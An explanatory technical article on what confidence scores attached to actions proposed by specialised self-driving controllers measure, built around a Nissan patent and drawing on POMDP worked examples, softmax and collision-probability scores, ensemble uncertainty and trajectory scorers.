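# Confidence scores on the actions proposed by specialised driving controllers

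## What is a candidate vehicle control action, and how does a controller choose one?

A candidate vehicle control action is a manoeuvre, such as "stop", "proceed" or "turn left", that one part of a self-driving system has proposed but the vehicle has not yet adopted. The term is used in designs that divide driving among specialised software controllers, with one handling intersections, another lane changes and another pedestrians. Each controller proposes an action for its own kind of traffic situation, and another component, the executor, receives the proposals and determines what the car does. A controller may also attach a confidence score to its proposal, a number from 0 to 1 meant to indicate how far the proposal can be trusted.

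The clearest statement of the idea is in Nissan's patent *Continual planning and metareasoning for controlling an autonomous vehicle* (US 10,836,405, filed in 2017). Most developers at the time built driving software from separate modules, and the patent is easiest to understand in that context.

### Where the decision sits

The modular design was standard for more than two decades. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes it as a chain that begins with cameras, radar and laser scanners collecting raw data. A localisation layer locates the car by matching the data to a map. Perception software finds nearby objects and estimates their positions and speeds, and prediction software forecasts where they will move over the next several seconds. A planning module uses the forecasts to generate a trajectory, and a control layer converts the trajectory into steering,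 throttle and brake commands.

Planning covers two jobs that are easy to run together. The software has to settle the manoeuvre (cross now, or wait), and it has to work out the exact path and speed. *Unifying Decision-Making and Trajectory-Planning in Unsignalized Intersections Using Time-Varying Potential Fields* (2026) sets out the manoeuvre problem for an intersection without traffic lights. The planner must either stop and let other vehicles pass or establish that the conflict zone, the patch of road where the paths cross, will be free in time. It has the road layout and its own route in advance, but only partial knowledge of what the other drivers intend. Candidate actions are answers to this kind of problem. The word "proceed" fixes no curve and no speed profile; software further down the chain fills those in. (That paper then folds both jobs into a single optimisation, so the line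 between them is a designer's choice.)

*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) repeats the usual argument for building in modules, which is that separate teams can develop separate parts and each part is a manageable problem. The same argument supports dividing the driving decision itself among scenario-specific controllers. The decision at a four-way stop depends on who arrived first and who has the right of way, while a lane change depends on the gap and the speed of the car behind. A controller that handles only one of these situations can use a much smaller model than one that has to handle them all.

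### From a detected scenario to a proposal

Nissan North America and the University of Massachusetts jointly own patent US 10,836,405, whose inventors are Kyle Hollins Wray, Stefan Witwicki and Shlomo Zilberstein. The patent's term for a specialised controller is "scenario-specific operational control evaluation module", or more plainly, a "scenario-specific controller".

After a passenger enters a destination, the system computes a route and a set of monitors scans it. The intersection monitor lists the junctions ahead and records how many roads meet at each one, whether there are lights or stop signs, and who has the right of way. The lane-change monitor finds the places where lanes merge. During the drive, the monitors also read sensor data to detect things that maps don't show, such as a pedestrian about to step off the kerb.

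When a monitor reports a scenario, the executor starts a new running copy of the matching type of controller, so two pedestrians can each have their own copy of the pedestrian controller. *Autonomous Vehicle Operational Management Control* (Wray, Witwicki and colleagues, 2019), an application the same group filed eight months earlier, gives a condition for this step. The system estimates the probability that the car and another object will reach the same place at the same time, starts a controller if that probability exceeds a threshold, and removes the controller once the probability has dropped back. The system can start several controllers for one stretch of road, such as the pedestrian and intersection controllers when a pedestrian is walking towards an intersection.

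Each running controller takes in sensor data and outputs the action that its model identifies as likely to be best for its scenario. In the patent's example, an intersection controller outputs "proceed", meaning that the car should go through the intersection, while a lane-change controller outputs "turn left", meaning that the car should merge left by two degrees. The other possible actions are similarly coarse: stop, accelerate, decelerate, maintain speed, and "advance", which means moving forward slowly by a few inches or a foot.

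In the earlier application, "proceed" means that the car carries on with whatever action the system had already identified. So in a controller built on that definition, "proceed" is closer to "no reason to stop here" than to an instruction to accelerate.

In some implementations of Nissan's patent, each controller outputs a confidence score along with its proposed action. A score above 0.95 may indicate very high confidence in the action, and a score below 0.5 may indicate relatively low confidence. The patent doesn't describe scores between these two ranges, give a formula for calculating a score, or report any test of whether proposals with high scores turn out better than those with low ones. The executor may adopt the proposal with the highest score, but the patent also lists other rules.

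In one variant, a controller's model produces several candidate actions with a score for each, and the controller forwards only the highest-scoring one to the executor. A proposal of "proceed" at 0.6 may therefore have been chosen over "stop" at 0.55, and the executor would have no record of the near tie.

US 10,836,405 describes a controller design but reports no road trial, simulation or error rate, so it doesn't show how well the controller drives. To get a patent, an applicant has to convince an examiner that the design is new and that a skilled engineer could build it, but doesn't have to show that it drives well. The published text still contains a drafter's note, "DEFINE SOLVING THE MODEL", at the step where the controller starts its main computation. The claims, the numbered paragraphs that define what the patent legally protects, cover the choice between a slow model and a fast one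 when time is limited, and don't mention the confidence score.

In *Online Decision-Making for Scalable Autonomous Systems*, Wray, Witwicki and Zilberstein (2017) built a version of the wider architecture for intersections, ran it through six scenarios in an industry-standard vehicle simulator and demonstrated it on a prototype car. This is some evidence that many small controllers can run side by side and yield one action, but it is not evidence about the two score bands.

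The patent also doesn't show what Nissan uses in its production cars. The next generation of ProPILOT, Nissan's driver-assistance system, will use Wayve AI Driver, software from the British company Wayve that the supplier Valeo will integrate, according to Leggett (2026), in *Valeo selected by Nissan as partner for ProPILOT*. Nissan Insider's *Nissan and Wayve sign agreements to deliver next generation driver assistance technology* reports that the first such model is due in Japan in fiscal year 2027. The choice fits a broader move towards end-to-end learning, in which developers train one large network to go from sensor data to steering and acceleration. Nebot and Berrio Perez date the decisive shift to 2024–2025, when such networks began to outperform modular systems. A network of this kind has no separate intersection controller that outputs an action such as "proceed", so there is no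 obvious place to attach a confidence score.

### Choosing an action when intentions are hidden

A scenario-specific controller needs a model to turn sensor data into "stop" or "proceed". The patent allows many kinds, from neural networks to hand-written rules, but its preferred choice is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model for choosing actions when the true state of the world can only be inferred from uncertain observations. This suits driving well because sensors can measure another car's position and speed but not its driver's intention.

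*Belief State Planning for Autonomously Navigating Urban Intersections* (Bouton, Cosgun and Kochenderfer, 2017) defines the components of a POMDP for a car waiting to turn at a T-junction without lights.

- The states, $S$, are the ways the world might be. Here a state holds the position and speed of every car, plus a hidden label for each other driver: keeping a constant speed, or speeding up or slowing down at a constant rate.
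- The actions, $A$, are what the car can do. Bouton and colleagues used four accelerations, from hard braking at −4 m/s² to speeding up at 2 m/s².
- The observations, $\Omega$, are what the sensors can report: noisy positions and speeds for the other cars, and never the hidden label. A function $O(a,s',o)$ gives the probability of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$.
- The transitions, $T(s,a,s')$, give the probability that the world moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ when the car takes action $a$.
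- The rewards, $R(s,a)$, put a number on each outcome. The T-junction model pays a reward for completing the turn, charges a small penalty for every action and a very large one for a collision.

Since the controller cannot observe the state, it keeps a belief: a probability for each possible state, written $b(s)$. After each action and observation it updates the belief by Bayes' rule,

$$b'(s') \;\propto\; O(a,s',o)\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s).$$

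The controller uses the transition model to calculate the probability of each state from its old probabilities, multiplies each result by how likely the new observation would be in that state, and rescales the products so they add up to 1.

The belief alone does not pick an action. For that the controller computes an action value, written $Q$, which is the total reward it can expect from taking an action now and acting well afterwards:

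$$Q(b,a) = \sum_{s} b(s)\,R(s,a) \;+\; \gamma \sum_{o} P(o\mid b,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(b',a').$$

The first term is the expected reward of the action itself. The second term adds up the value of the best next action after each possible observation, weighted by that observation's probability. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The controller proposes the action with the highest $Q$.

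### A worked example: the car that may yield

Suppose a car is approaching an intersection and another is coming from the side. Based on past traffic, the car's controller starts with a probability of 0.7 that the other driver will yield. The probability that the sensors report the other car slowing is 0.8 if the driver is going to yield and 0.1 if not, since people also slow down for other reasons and sensors make mistakes. Going has a reward of +10 if the other driver yields and −1000 if not. Waiting has a reward of −1 because of the lost time.

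Before any observation, going has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 1000 = −293, and the controller waits.

Then the sensors report that the other car is slowing. This could happen in two ways: the driver will yield and the car slows, with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, or the driver will not yield but the sensors still report slowing, with probability 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. The new belief that the driver will yield is 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.03), or about 0.949. The expected value of going is then 0.949 × 10 − 0.051 × 1000, or about −41, so waiting, at −1, is still far better.

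After a second report of slowing, the controller multiplies the two numbers again, giving 0.448 and 0.003, and the belief rises to 0.993. Going is now worth about +3.3, so the controller proposes to go.

| Reports of slowing | Belief that the other driver will yield | Expected value of going | Value of waiting | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | −293 | −1 | wait |
| 1 | 0.949 | −41 | −1 | wait |
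| 2 | 0.993 | +3.3 | −1 | go |

The proposed action switches between waiting and going at a belief of about 0.989, where the two are worth the same. This threshold follows from the rewards of +10, −1000 and −1 rather than being set separately. Bouton and colleagues also changed the car's behaviour through the rewards in their T-junction model. When they raised the penalty per action, the car crossed sooner, with a higher risk of collision.

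The example also assumes that the two sensor reports are independent given the driver's intention. If a single flaw, such as a badly aligned radar, caused both reports, the second adds little evidence and 0.993 is too high.

The largest simplification is that the example shrinks a POMDP to a single step. It gives waiting a value of −1 and leaves out the second term of the formula for $Q$, which would add the value of the information gained by waiting. Suppose that, after the second report, the controller looks one step further ahead, with no discounting. If it waits once more, there is a chance of about 0.80 that the sensors report slowing a third time, which would raise the belief above 0.999 and the value of going to about +9.2. Otherwise the controller waits again at −1. Waiting is then worth −1 + 0.80 × 9.2 − 0.20 × 1, or roughly +6.1, compared with +3.3 for going at once. A controller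 with a longer horizon would therefore wait for another report, provided that the other driver's intention stays the same in the meantime.

### When there is no time to finish the calculation

Working through many steps, possible states and possible observations takes a lot of computing. Nissan allows "a number of seconds or minutes" for solving a model, which is a long time for a car approaching a junction. Each controller therefore has a preferred model, typically a POMDP, and one or more fallback models that need less computation. The main fallback is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has states, actions, transitions and rewards but treats the observed state as the true one. A fallback can also be a hand-written rule, such as an instruction to pull over and return control to the driver.

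The controller first checks whether the car's memory already holds a full solution for the type of scenario ahead, such as a four-way stop with stop signs, and uses it if so. If not, it looks up roughly how long the preferred model takes to solve and compares that with the time left before the car arrives. For example, a car travelling at 15 metres a second, 120 metres from a junction, has eight seconds. The controller would start solving the preferred model if that took five seconds, but would turn to a fallback if it took twenty.

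Estimates can be wrong, so the controller keeps checking its progress after it starts solving. Each iteration improves the current plan a little, and the controller then computes the plan's expected value. The solution has converged when that value stops changing. If the car will arrive before then, the controller checks how close the solution is to convergence. In the patent's example, the controller uses the solution if it is more than 80% converged and otherwise switches to a fallback. The patent doesn't specify how to convert the shrinking difference between successive values into a percentage.

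The crudest model will tend to handle the most sudden hazards, unless memory holds a solution for that type of scenario. This consequence deserves more attention than the patent gives it. Junctions on the route are known minutes ahead, so there is time to solve the good model for them, but a jaywalker appears with only a second or two to spare.

How much the car loses by falling back to an MDP depends on how the MDP is designed. In the side-road example, suppose the MDP has "the other driver is yielding" as a state, and the perception software reports this state as a fact after the first sign of slowing. The MDP then assigns going a value of +10 and proposes to go, while the POMDP assigns it −41. An engineer could instead write the 0.7 into the MDP's transitions as a fixed probability. That MDP would wait, but it would keep waiting however often the other car slowed, because it has no belief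 to update.

Simulations give mixed evidence on how much it matters how a controller chooses its action. *Assistive Decision-Making for Right of Way Navigation at Uncontrolled Intersections* (Tiwari, Vazhaeparampil and Preston, 2025) models a four-way intersection as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), with stop, yield and go as the actions to recommend to a human driver. The study compared hand-written traffic rules with three approximate POMDP planners in 60 simulated scenarios. About a third of these were deliberately hostile, with drivers running stop signs and several cars arriving at once. The rules avoided a collision in 61.7% of runs, two of the planners in 93.3%, and the third planner in either 97.5% or 98.9% (the paper gives both figures). The results are preliminary, and the team wrote the rules themselves as a baseline, so a more careful rule set might narrow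 the gap.

Bouton and colleagues compared a POMDP planner with a simple rule that crosses only when the next car is more than 4.5 seconds away. On right turns, both succeeded in all one thousand simulations, and the planner crossed faster. On left turns, the rule again had no failures, while the planner collided in 0.2% of runs and succeeded in 99.0%. The comparison somewhat favoured the rule, because the team had picked 4.5 seconds for producing no collisions in that same traffic and had deliberately given the planner a model of other drivers that differed from the simulator's. Still, a simple rule that suits its conditions can outperform a sophisticated planner whose model of other drivers is slightly wrong, so switching to a simpler fallback does not always make the driving worse.

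The time pressure has eased since 2017. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Vec-QMDP*, tested a POMDP planner on nuPlan, a large benchmark that replays and simulates recorded traffic. The planner took 9 to 14 milliseconds per decision, or 65 milliseconds including the prediction of other road users. An older planner of the same family took 503 milliseconds for the planning alone. The tests ran on a server processor. Earlier results for this kind of code suggest that a chip suited to a car would be about 2.2 times slower, so planning would still take only about 30 milliseconds.

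The newer planner takes less than "seconds or minutes" partly because it solves a smaller problem. Nissan's controller solves a whole type of scenario and stores the solution, while the newer planner searches forward only from the current belief, over nine manoeuvres, 64 sampled futures and eight seconds of driving. It stops when the action values settle or when it reaches its time limit, so even an unfinished search yields an action. This is much like the patent's partial solution, but the newer planner has no second model to fall back on.

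To gain this speed, Jin and colleagues assume that all uncertainty disappears after the first action. In the side-road car example, this assumption values one more wait at about +8.9 instead of +6.1, because it implies that the controller will know the driver's intention for certain a moment later. Jin and colleagues name this as their main limitation, since such a planner cannot properly weigh actions taken to gain information. The assumption did little visible harm on the benchmark, where the planner scored slightly higher than the slower POMDP planners, including on the hardest scenes.

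### Three numbers that are easy to confuse

The patent describes its controllers using "0.95", "80%" and "highest ranked" within a few pages. These measure different things, though a reader may mistake them for versions of one quantity.

| Number | What it describes | What goes into it | What it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | A proposed action | Unspecified | Which proposal a controller forwards or the executor adopts, in some versions |
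| Ranking score | An upcoming scenario | Distance to the scenario and how critical it is | Which controllers the executor starts first |
| Degree of convergence | The progress of a solver | Change in expected value from one iteration to the next | Whether the controller uses a partial solution or a fallback |

The car's computers cannot run every controller at once, so the executor uses a ranking score to choose which ones to start. It scores each upcoming scenario by its distance and criticality, then starts controllers for the top few, perhaps three. A crossing of two main roads counts as more critical than a junction where the car has the right of way. When something unexpected turns up, the executor recomputes all the ranking scores. A new scenario's controller has not yet proposed an action when the scenario is ranked, so the ranking score cannot indicate whether a proposal is sound.

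The degree of convergence is closer to the confidence score and therefore the more tempting to mistake for it. Nissan does attribute a higher degree of reliability to actions from a fully solved model. But convergence only records that further computation has stopped changing the answer. A solver that has the wrong probability for drivers yielding will converge just as neatly as one that has the right probability, and "80% converged" does not mean an 80% chance that the action is correct. Nor does the patent link the two numbers by, for instance, lowering the confidence score of an action that came from a partial solution or a fallback. (The word "convergence" also appears in the earlier application for the paths of two vehicles meeting, which is a different matter again.)

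The ranking score, the degree of convergence and the belief about another driver can easily differ at a single junction. For example, a busy crossing 50 metres ahead may have the highest ranking score on the route because it is near and critical. The degree of convergence is complete because the car has met this type of crossing before and has a full solution in memory. But the only other car in view is behaving so erratically that the belief about whether it will yield is near one half, so the controller still does not know what the other driver will do, even though it has nothing left to compute.

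## What does the confidence score measure?

Nissan's patent does not define the confidence score, but it is presumably not the probability of avoiding a collision. The patent lets the executor take either the action with the highest score or, under a separate rule, the action least likely to cause a collision. If the score were the probability of avoiding a collision, these two rules would be the same.

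The numbers available for a confidence score also depend on the kind of model a controller runs. A POMDP has a belief and a set of action values, while a neural network usually has output probabilities. A hand-written rule has none of these, so an engineer would have to choose a constant as its score. Two controllers in the same car could therefore both report 0.9 but measure different things.

We can work out most of the candidates from the example of the car that may yield. The controller in that example proposes to wait after one report of slowing, when its belief is 0.949, and to go after two, when its belief is 0.993.

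### Belief in a hidden state

The simplest candidate is the belief itself. After two reports, its 0.993 would fall in the patent's band for very high confidence.

But a belief is about the other driver, not the proposed action. If the controller attached its 0.949 to "wait" after the first report, the executor would receive a high score for waiting, even though 0.949 is the probability that waiting is unnecessary.

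A designer could instead score each action by the probability that it will turn out to be the better choice, but some actions that are clearly right would then get low scores. "Go" after two reports would score 0.993, which looks sensible. "Wait" after one report would score 0.051, the chance that the other driver doesn't yield, which is well inside the low-confidence band. Waiting was still clearly right, because it was worth −1 and going was worth −41. Similarly, a driver is right to slow down beside a stopped bus even though usually nobody steps out.

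The action most likely to prove best in hindsight is not always the best one to take now, because that probability doesn't account for the stakes. Cautious actions are typically unnecessary but very valuable on the rare occasions when they matter, so a score based on hindsight will consistently rate them low.

A belief also covers only the states that a designer wrote into the model. Nissan suggests capping their number, for instance at the 300 most probable. In the yielding-car model, the other driver either yields or doesn't. The model has no separate state for a driver who slows to look for a house number and then speeds up again, so each further report of slowing raises the belief that the driver will yield.

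Newer planners may not use Bayes' rule. Jin and colleagues take the belief from a neural network that predicts several possible paths for each road user, so any errors in its predictions carry over to the belief. *DriveMind* (2026) describes a planner that keeps a set of weighted hypotheses about the scene and summarises its uncertainty as the entropy of the weights, $-\sum_k w_k \log w_k$. Entropy is zero when one hypothesis has all the weight and highest when all have equal weight. For the yielding car, it falls from 0.61 before any report to 0.04 after two. Low entropy means that one hypothesis has most of the weight, but that hypothesis may still be wrong.

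### Action values and the softmax

Another natural candidate is the gap between the highest action value and the next highest, which estimates how much the car would lose by taking the next-best action. After the second report, going is worth 3.28 and waiting −1, so the gap is 4.28. The gap depends on the belief, the rewards and how many future steps the controller considers.

This gap is useful, but it isn't a number between 0 and 1, and the designer chooses its unit (here, the penalty for waiting once). A small gap doesn't necessarily indicate a problem. Passing a parked van with 1.2 metres of clearance may be almost as good as passing with 1.3, in which case it hardly matters which the controller picks.

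The usual way to squeeze action values into the range from 0 to 1 is the softmax function,

$$p(a)=\frac{e^{Q(a)/\tau}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(a')/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$, the temperature, sets how strongly a difference in value shows up in the result. At a temperature of 1, "go" scores 0.986 after the second report. At 10 it scores 0.605, and at 100 it scores 0.511. The belief, the rewards and the proposal are the same in all three cases, and nothing about the junction favours one temperature over another.

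The scale of the rewards has the same effect. Dividing every reward by ten lowers the score at temperature 1 from 0.986 to 0.605 without changing any decision. The patent suggests a reward function that gives −1 in every state except the goal, so an action's value roughly reflects the number of steps to the goal. With those rewards, an action that saves two steps scores 0.88 at temperature 1, regardless of the traffic.

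The score also depends on how far ahead the controller plans. If it looks one step further ahead, waiting for a third report is worth about 6.1, and the score for going at once drops from 0.986 to about 0.06.

A softmax also compares the options only with each other. If waiting is worth −500 and going −510, waiting scores above 0.9999, although both are terrible. An engineer can choose the temperature by fitting the scores to recorded outcomes. Until then, a softmax score carries no more information than the action values, and its resemblance to a probability is misleading.

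A confidence score doesn't have to be a probability to be useful. The planner in *Expand-and-Prune* (2026) applies a softmax with a temperature to its trajectory scores to get a "confidence distribution", then uses the distribution's entropy to set how many candidates to keep for refinement. A bad temperature wastes computing or discards a useful candidate, but the planner does not treat the confidence value as the chance of a safe crossing.

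### The share of futures without a collision

A controller can also draw many possible futures from its belief, simulate the proposed action in each, and calculate the fraction that end without a collision. The score depends on the belief, a model of how everyone moves, and a definition of a collision. In the yielding-car example, if going always causes a crash when the other driver doesn't yield, "go" scores 0.993 after two reports.

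Waiting scores 1 in the same example. An executor that always chose the highest-scoring action would never cross, so it can use the score to rule out an action but needs something else to choose one. The score can also be too high when the sample is small. Jin and colleagues' planner samples 64 futures. If each future has a 0.7% chance of containing a driver who doesn't yield, there is a 65% chance that none of the 64 contains one, and the score is then 1.

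McGill, Rosman and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Risk Metrics for Navigating Occluded Intersections*, estimated a similar quantity without sampling, for junctions where buildings hide the cross traffic. They divided each lane into short segments and tracked the probability that each segment contains a car. They updated this probability using sensor reports, assuming that the sensors report a car 85% of the time when one is present and 5% of the time when none is. Hidden segments get no such update, so their probability depends on how busy the road is and on the estimates for neighbouring segments.

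McGill and colleagues then estimated the chance of an incident if a segment does contain a car. It is 0 if that car is too far away to arrive before the turn is over and 1 if it is too close to stop comfortably. In between, it falls with distance, because a driver further away has more time to notice. The risk adds up the products:

$$r=\sum_i P(\text{incident}\mid\text{car in }i)\;P(\text{car in }i\mid\text{observations}).$$

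$r$ is the expected number of incidents, not the probability of a collision, and "incident" includes near misses, hard braking and cutting someone off. For example, three cars that are certain to be there and too close give $r=3$. The sum is an upper bound on the probability of at least one incident, and is close to that probability when the risk is low. The car entered the junction when $r$ fell below 0.02, and otherwise crept forward for a better view.

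The tests used one-tenth-scale model cars turning left across a loop of six others. The risk-based controller completed 80% of 50 turns without touching another car, while a rule that waits for a large enough gap completed 70% of 40. With so few runs, that difference could easily be chance, and the gap rule did better, by 80% to 70%, in one set of trials with slower traffic and a larger required gap. If the model had been accurate on this track, a limit of 0.02 should have allowed an incident in at most about one turn in 50, but ten of the 50 turns failed. A person set the speed in 20 of the 50 turns, though the system could override it. According to MIT News' *Better autonomous “reasoning” at tricky intersections*, the model still needed far more rigorous testing before use in production vehicles.

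A planner from November 2026 outputs something closer to a true probability. Li, Que and colleagues (2026), in *CoSel*, score each candidate trajectory $c$ by the probability that the car can keep following it without a predicted collision:

$$P_c=\prod_i\Big[(1-e_i)+e_i\sum_m w_{im}\,s_c(i,m)\Big].$$

Here $e_i$ is the probability that detected object $i$ really exists, $w_{im}$ is the probability that it takes predicted path $m$, and $s_c(i,m)$ is 1 if that path stays clear of the car and 0 if not. Suppose a pedestrian exists with probability 0.8 and has a 25% chance of stepping into the car's path. The pedestrian's factor is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.8. If a cyclist contributes a factor of 0.9, the trajectory scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

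Multiplying the factors is only correct if road users move independently. Two pedestrians walking hand in hand, each with a factor of 0.8, give a product of 0.64, but they will step out together or not at all, so the true figure is nearer 0.8. Here the error is on the cautious side, and Li and colleagues found the same tendency when they checked predicted risks against simulated collisions.

The score is less cautious about undetected objects, which add no factor to it. If a child is hidden from every sensor, the score is the same as if the pavement were empty. McGill and colleagues, by contrast, assign some probability to a car being on road segments that the sensors can't see. Li and colleagues address the problem by adding viewpoints, using detections from roadside units and other vehicles.

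Some systems simulate the camera images instead of the traffic. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) forecasts what a camera-driven car will see over the next $k$ frames and estimates the probability that it stays on the track. Small forecasting errors accumulate, and after enough frames the predicted images no longer resemble those the safety evaluator was trained on. The score then depends on how the evaluator handles unfamiliar images.

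### Uncertainty about traffic and uncertainty about the model

Every score so far is calculated from a model on the assumption that the model is correct. The 0.993 is based on the sensors reporting slowing 10% of the time when the other driver won't yield. If the true figure is 20%, the belief after two reports is 0.974 and going is worth −16.3. If it is 5%, the belief is 0.998 and going is worth +8.3. A controller using only the 10% figure reports 0.993 in either case and doesn't indicate that its proposal depends on a figure that may be a guess.

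*Ensemble Quantile Networks* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty, using examples from intersections. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the outcome, such as whether a car will emerge from behind a building. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, such as when a system trained only on normal traffic encounters a speeding driver. More training data reduces only epistemic uncertainty. Uncertainty about another driver's intention is a borderline case, because watching the car for longer reduces it. Hoel and colleagues count it as aleatoric, since no amount of training reveals what a particular driver is about to do.

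Running several versions of a model and comparing their answers partly reveals epistemic uncertainty. The last row of the table shows this comparison for the yielding car, with false-report rates of 5%, 10% and 20%.

| Possible score | What it estimates | "Wait" after one report | "Go" after two reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in yielding | The other driver's intention | 0.949 | 0.993 |
| Hindsight probability | Whether the proposal will prove to have been the better choice | 0.051 | 0.993 |
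| Gap in action value | The loss from taking the other action | 40.4 | 4.3 |
| Softmax, temperature 1 | Value relative to the other action | above 0.999 | 0.986 |
| Softmax, temperature 10 | Value relative to the other action | 0.983 | 0.605 |
| Share of futures without a collision | Safety, if the model is right | 1 | 0.993 |
| Agreement among three versions of the model | Whether the proposal survives a change of assumptions | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

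"Wait" has the lowest hindsight probability in the table, although all the models agree on it. "Go" looks nearly certain by most measures, but a plausible change to one assumption reverses it.

Learned controllers can make the same comparison with an ensemble, a group of neural networks trained on the same task. In *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*, Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020) trained ten networks to estimate action values in simulated junctions with up to four other cars. The actions were to take the way, give way, or follow one of the other cars. Each network learned from its own random selection of the experience.

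Training each network on a different sample of the data does not ensure that the networks disagree in unfamiliar situations. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) point out in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that resampling has no mechanism for uncertainty that does not come from the observed data. Ten networks that have never met a speeding car may all extrapolate in the same way and agree. The remedy is to add to each network's output the output of a second network, whose random weights never change. The first network is trained to compensate for the second in familiar situations. It has not learned to do so in unfamiliar ones, so the ten sums differ there.

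Hoel and colleagues measured the disagreement as the standard deviation of the ten values divided by their mean. After training it was typically about 0.04, and 99% of the time it stayed below 0.15, so they set the limit at 0.2. The controller ignored any action whose disagreement exceeded the limit, and if every action did, the car gave way and braked harder than usual.

In the 100 test runs, the trained controller still crashed occasionally without the limit but never with it. In one of the crashes, the disagreement rose sharply just as the controller was making its mistakes. The team then raised the speed of the other cars to as much as 20 metres per second, from the 8 to 12 they had aimed for in training, and the limit prevented most of the collisions. In one such case, the action values indicated that the car would clear the crossing in time, and only the disagreement showed that something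 was wrong.

These are good results for a simple method, but a hundred runs without a crash are compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 3%. Speed was the only unfamiliar condition in the test. Dividing by the mean also greatly inflates the ratio when an action's average value is near zero, even if the networks roughly agree.

The 2021 study measured both kinds of uncertainty. Each network estimated the whole range of possible returns (total rewards) for an action. The spread within that range measures aleatoric uncertainty, and the spread between the networks' averages measures epistemic uncertainty. The average return alone can hide a high risk of crashing. At a blind junction with sparse traffic, a controller that maximised the average return drove through at full speed and crashed in 10.8% of runs, because the reward for crossing and the penalty for a crash were the same size.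 A version trained on the worst half of the outcomes crashed in 0.1% of runs and took about 24 seconds instead of 16.

Hoel and colleagues tested the combined method in dense traffic, with a limit on each kind of uncertainty. They did 1,000 runs for each of five training attempts.

| Limits in force | Collisions | Mean crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| Aleatoric, at 1.5 | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
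| Aleatoric at 1.5 and epistemic at 1.0 | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

Even in traffic like that of the training runs, the epistemic limit removed the remaining collisions, and it added less than two seconds to the crossing time. The team attributes this to some dangerous situations being so rare in training that they remain unfamiliar. The limits of 1.5 and 1.0 depend on the size of the rewards, so they would not apply to another controller. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) keeps the distinction, using epistemic uncertainty to decide when a learner needs expert advice and testing aleatoric uncertainty as a safeguard during driving.

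"Confidence" can also refer to a value estimate rather than an action. *HyPlan* (2025) describes a POMDP planner that gets value estimates from a trained network, along with the network's confidence in each one. When an estimate and its confidence are both high, the planner stops searching sooner. The confidence score controls how long the planner computes, much like the patent's degree of convergence.

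### What a trajectory score contains

Most planners published in 2025 and 2026 score whole trajectories instead of actions such as "stop". *DriveSuprim* (2025) defines selection-based planning as a method in which the designers fix a set of trajectories in advance, a network scores each one for the current scene, and the car follows the one with the highest score. According to *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025), early scoring networks learned to score each trajectory by how close it was to the one a human driver had taken, and later networks learned to score it on several rule-based measures of good driving.

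If a network is trained only to drive as people do, its confidence score for an action is roughly the probability that a person would have driven that way. The score therefore reflects people's habits, including bad ones. It also depends on how finely the designers divided the possible actions. If there are 200 nearly identical ways to stop and the network gives stopping a total probability of 0.9, each of them may score only 0.0045.

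Scorers that use several measures keep more of the information. The planner in *PlanWAM* (2026) makes six predictions for each of 64 candidates, covering collisions, staying on the drivable area, time to collision, progress, direction of travel and comfort. The planner in *AXE* (2026) scores 8,192 trajectories by multiplying the predictions for avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable area and making progress, then adding a term for resemblance to recorded driving. That term has full weight in the first round, so the total can reach 2 if each prediction lies between 0 and 1.

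Such a total is hard to read as confidence, even after rescaling. A slow, safe trajectory that scores 0.99 for avoiding collisions, 0.99 for staying on the road and 0.5 for progress has a product of 0.49, and so does a fast one that scores 0.5 for avoiding collisions and 0.99 for the other two. The ranking may still work well on average, but an executor that received only the 0.49 could not distinguish a slow proposal from a dangerous one. The network's training labels came from simulating each trajectory for four seconds, so a crash in the fifth second doesn't affect them.

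*SUPER-AD* (2025) accounts for uncertainty in perception more directly. It gives each patch of road a safety score that moves towards 0.5 as the perception network becomes less certain. A trajectory gets the lowest score along its path, so one uncertain patch can lower the score of the whole trajectory. The uncertainty estimate still comes from a single network's output, so an unfamiliar object that the network confidently labels as road would not lower the score.

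Scores are also least informative when the choice between actions is closest. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the predicted and actual costs of candidate actions in a pushing task. For one model, the rank correlation was 0.90 across all candidates and 0.11 among the four it rated best, so its score could separate good actions from bad ones but was little help in choosing among those four.

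### Token probabilities and stated confidence

Language models and vision-language models, which take images as well as text, provide two further numbers. One comes from the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, the words and word fragments it produces one at a time. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a plan gives the probability of that exact text. *UNCAP* (2025) uses the negative logarithm of this product as its confidence score, so a larger score means less confidence. It scores plans such as waiting for the vehicle on the right and then proceeding.

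The token probability measures how likely the model is to produce that wording, and only indirectly how good the plan is. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a plan of five tokens scores 0.77 and the same plan written in twenty tokens scores 0.36. Adjusting for length helps, but a model can still split its probability between two phrasings of the same manoeuvre.

The other number is a rating the model writes when asked how sure it is. Yao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Making with Lightweight Confidence-Aware Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, ran a large language model ten times on each traffic scene, with some randomness, and recorded the action chosen in each run. The same model then rated each choice from 0.0 to 1.0. The team added up the ratings for each action and divided by the sum of all ten ratings. If six runs chose slowing down, each rated 0.8, and four chose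 cruising, each rated 0.9, the scores would be 0.57 and 0.43. To get a model that could run in a car, the team trained a much smaller one to predict these scores directly.

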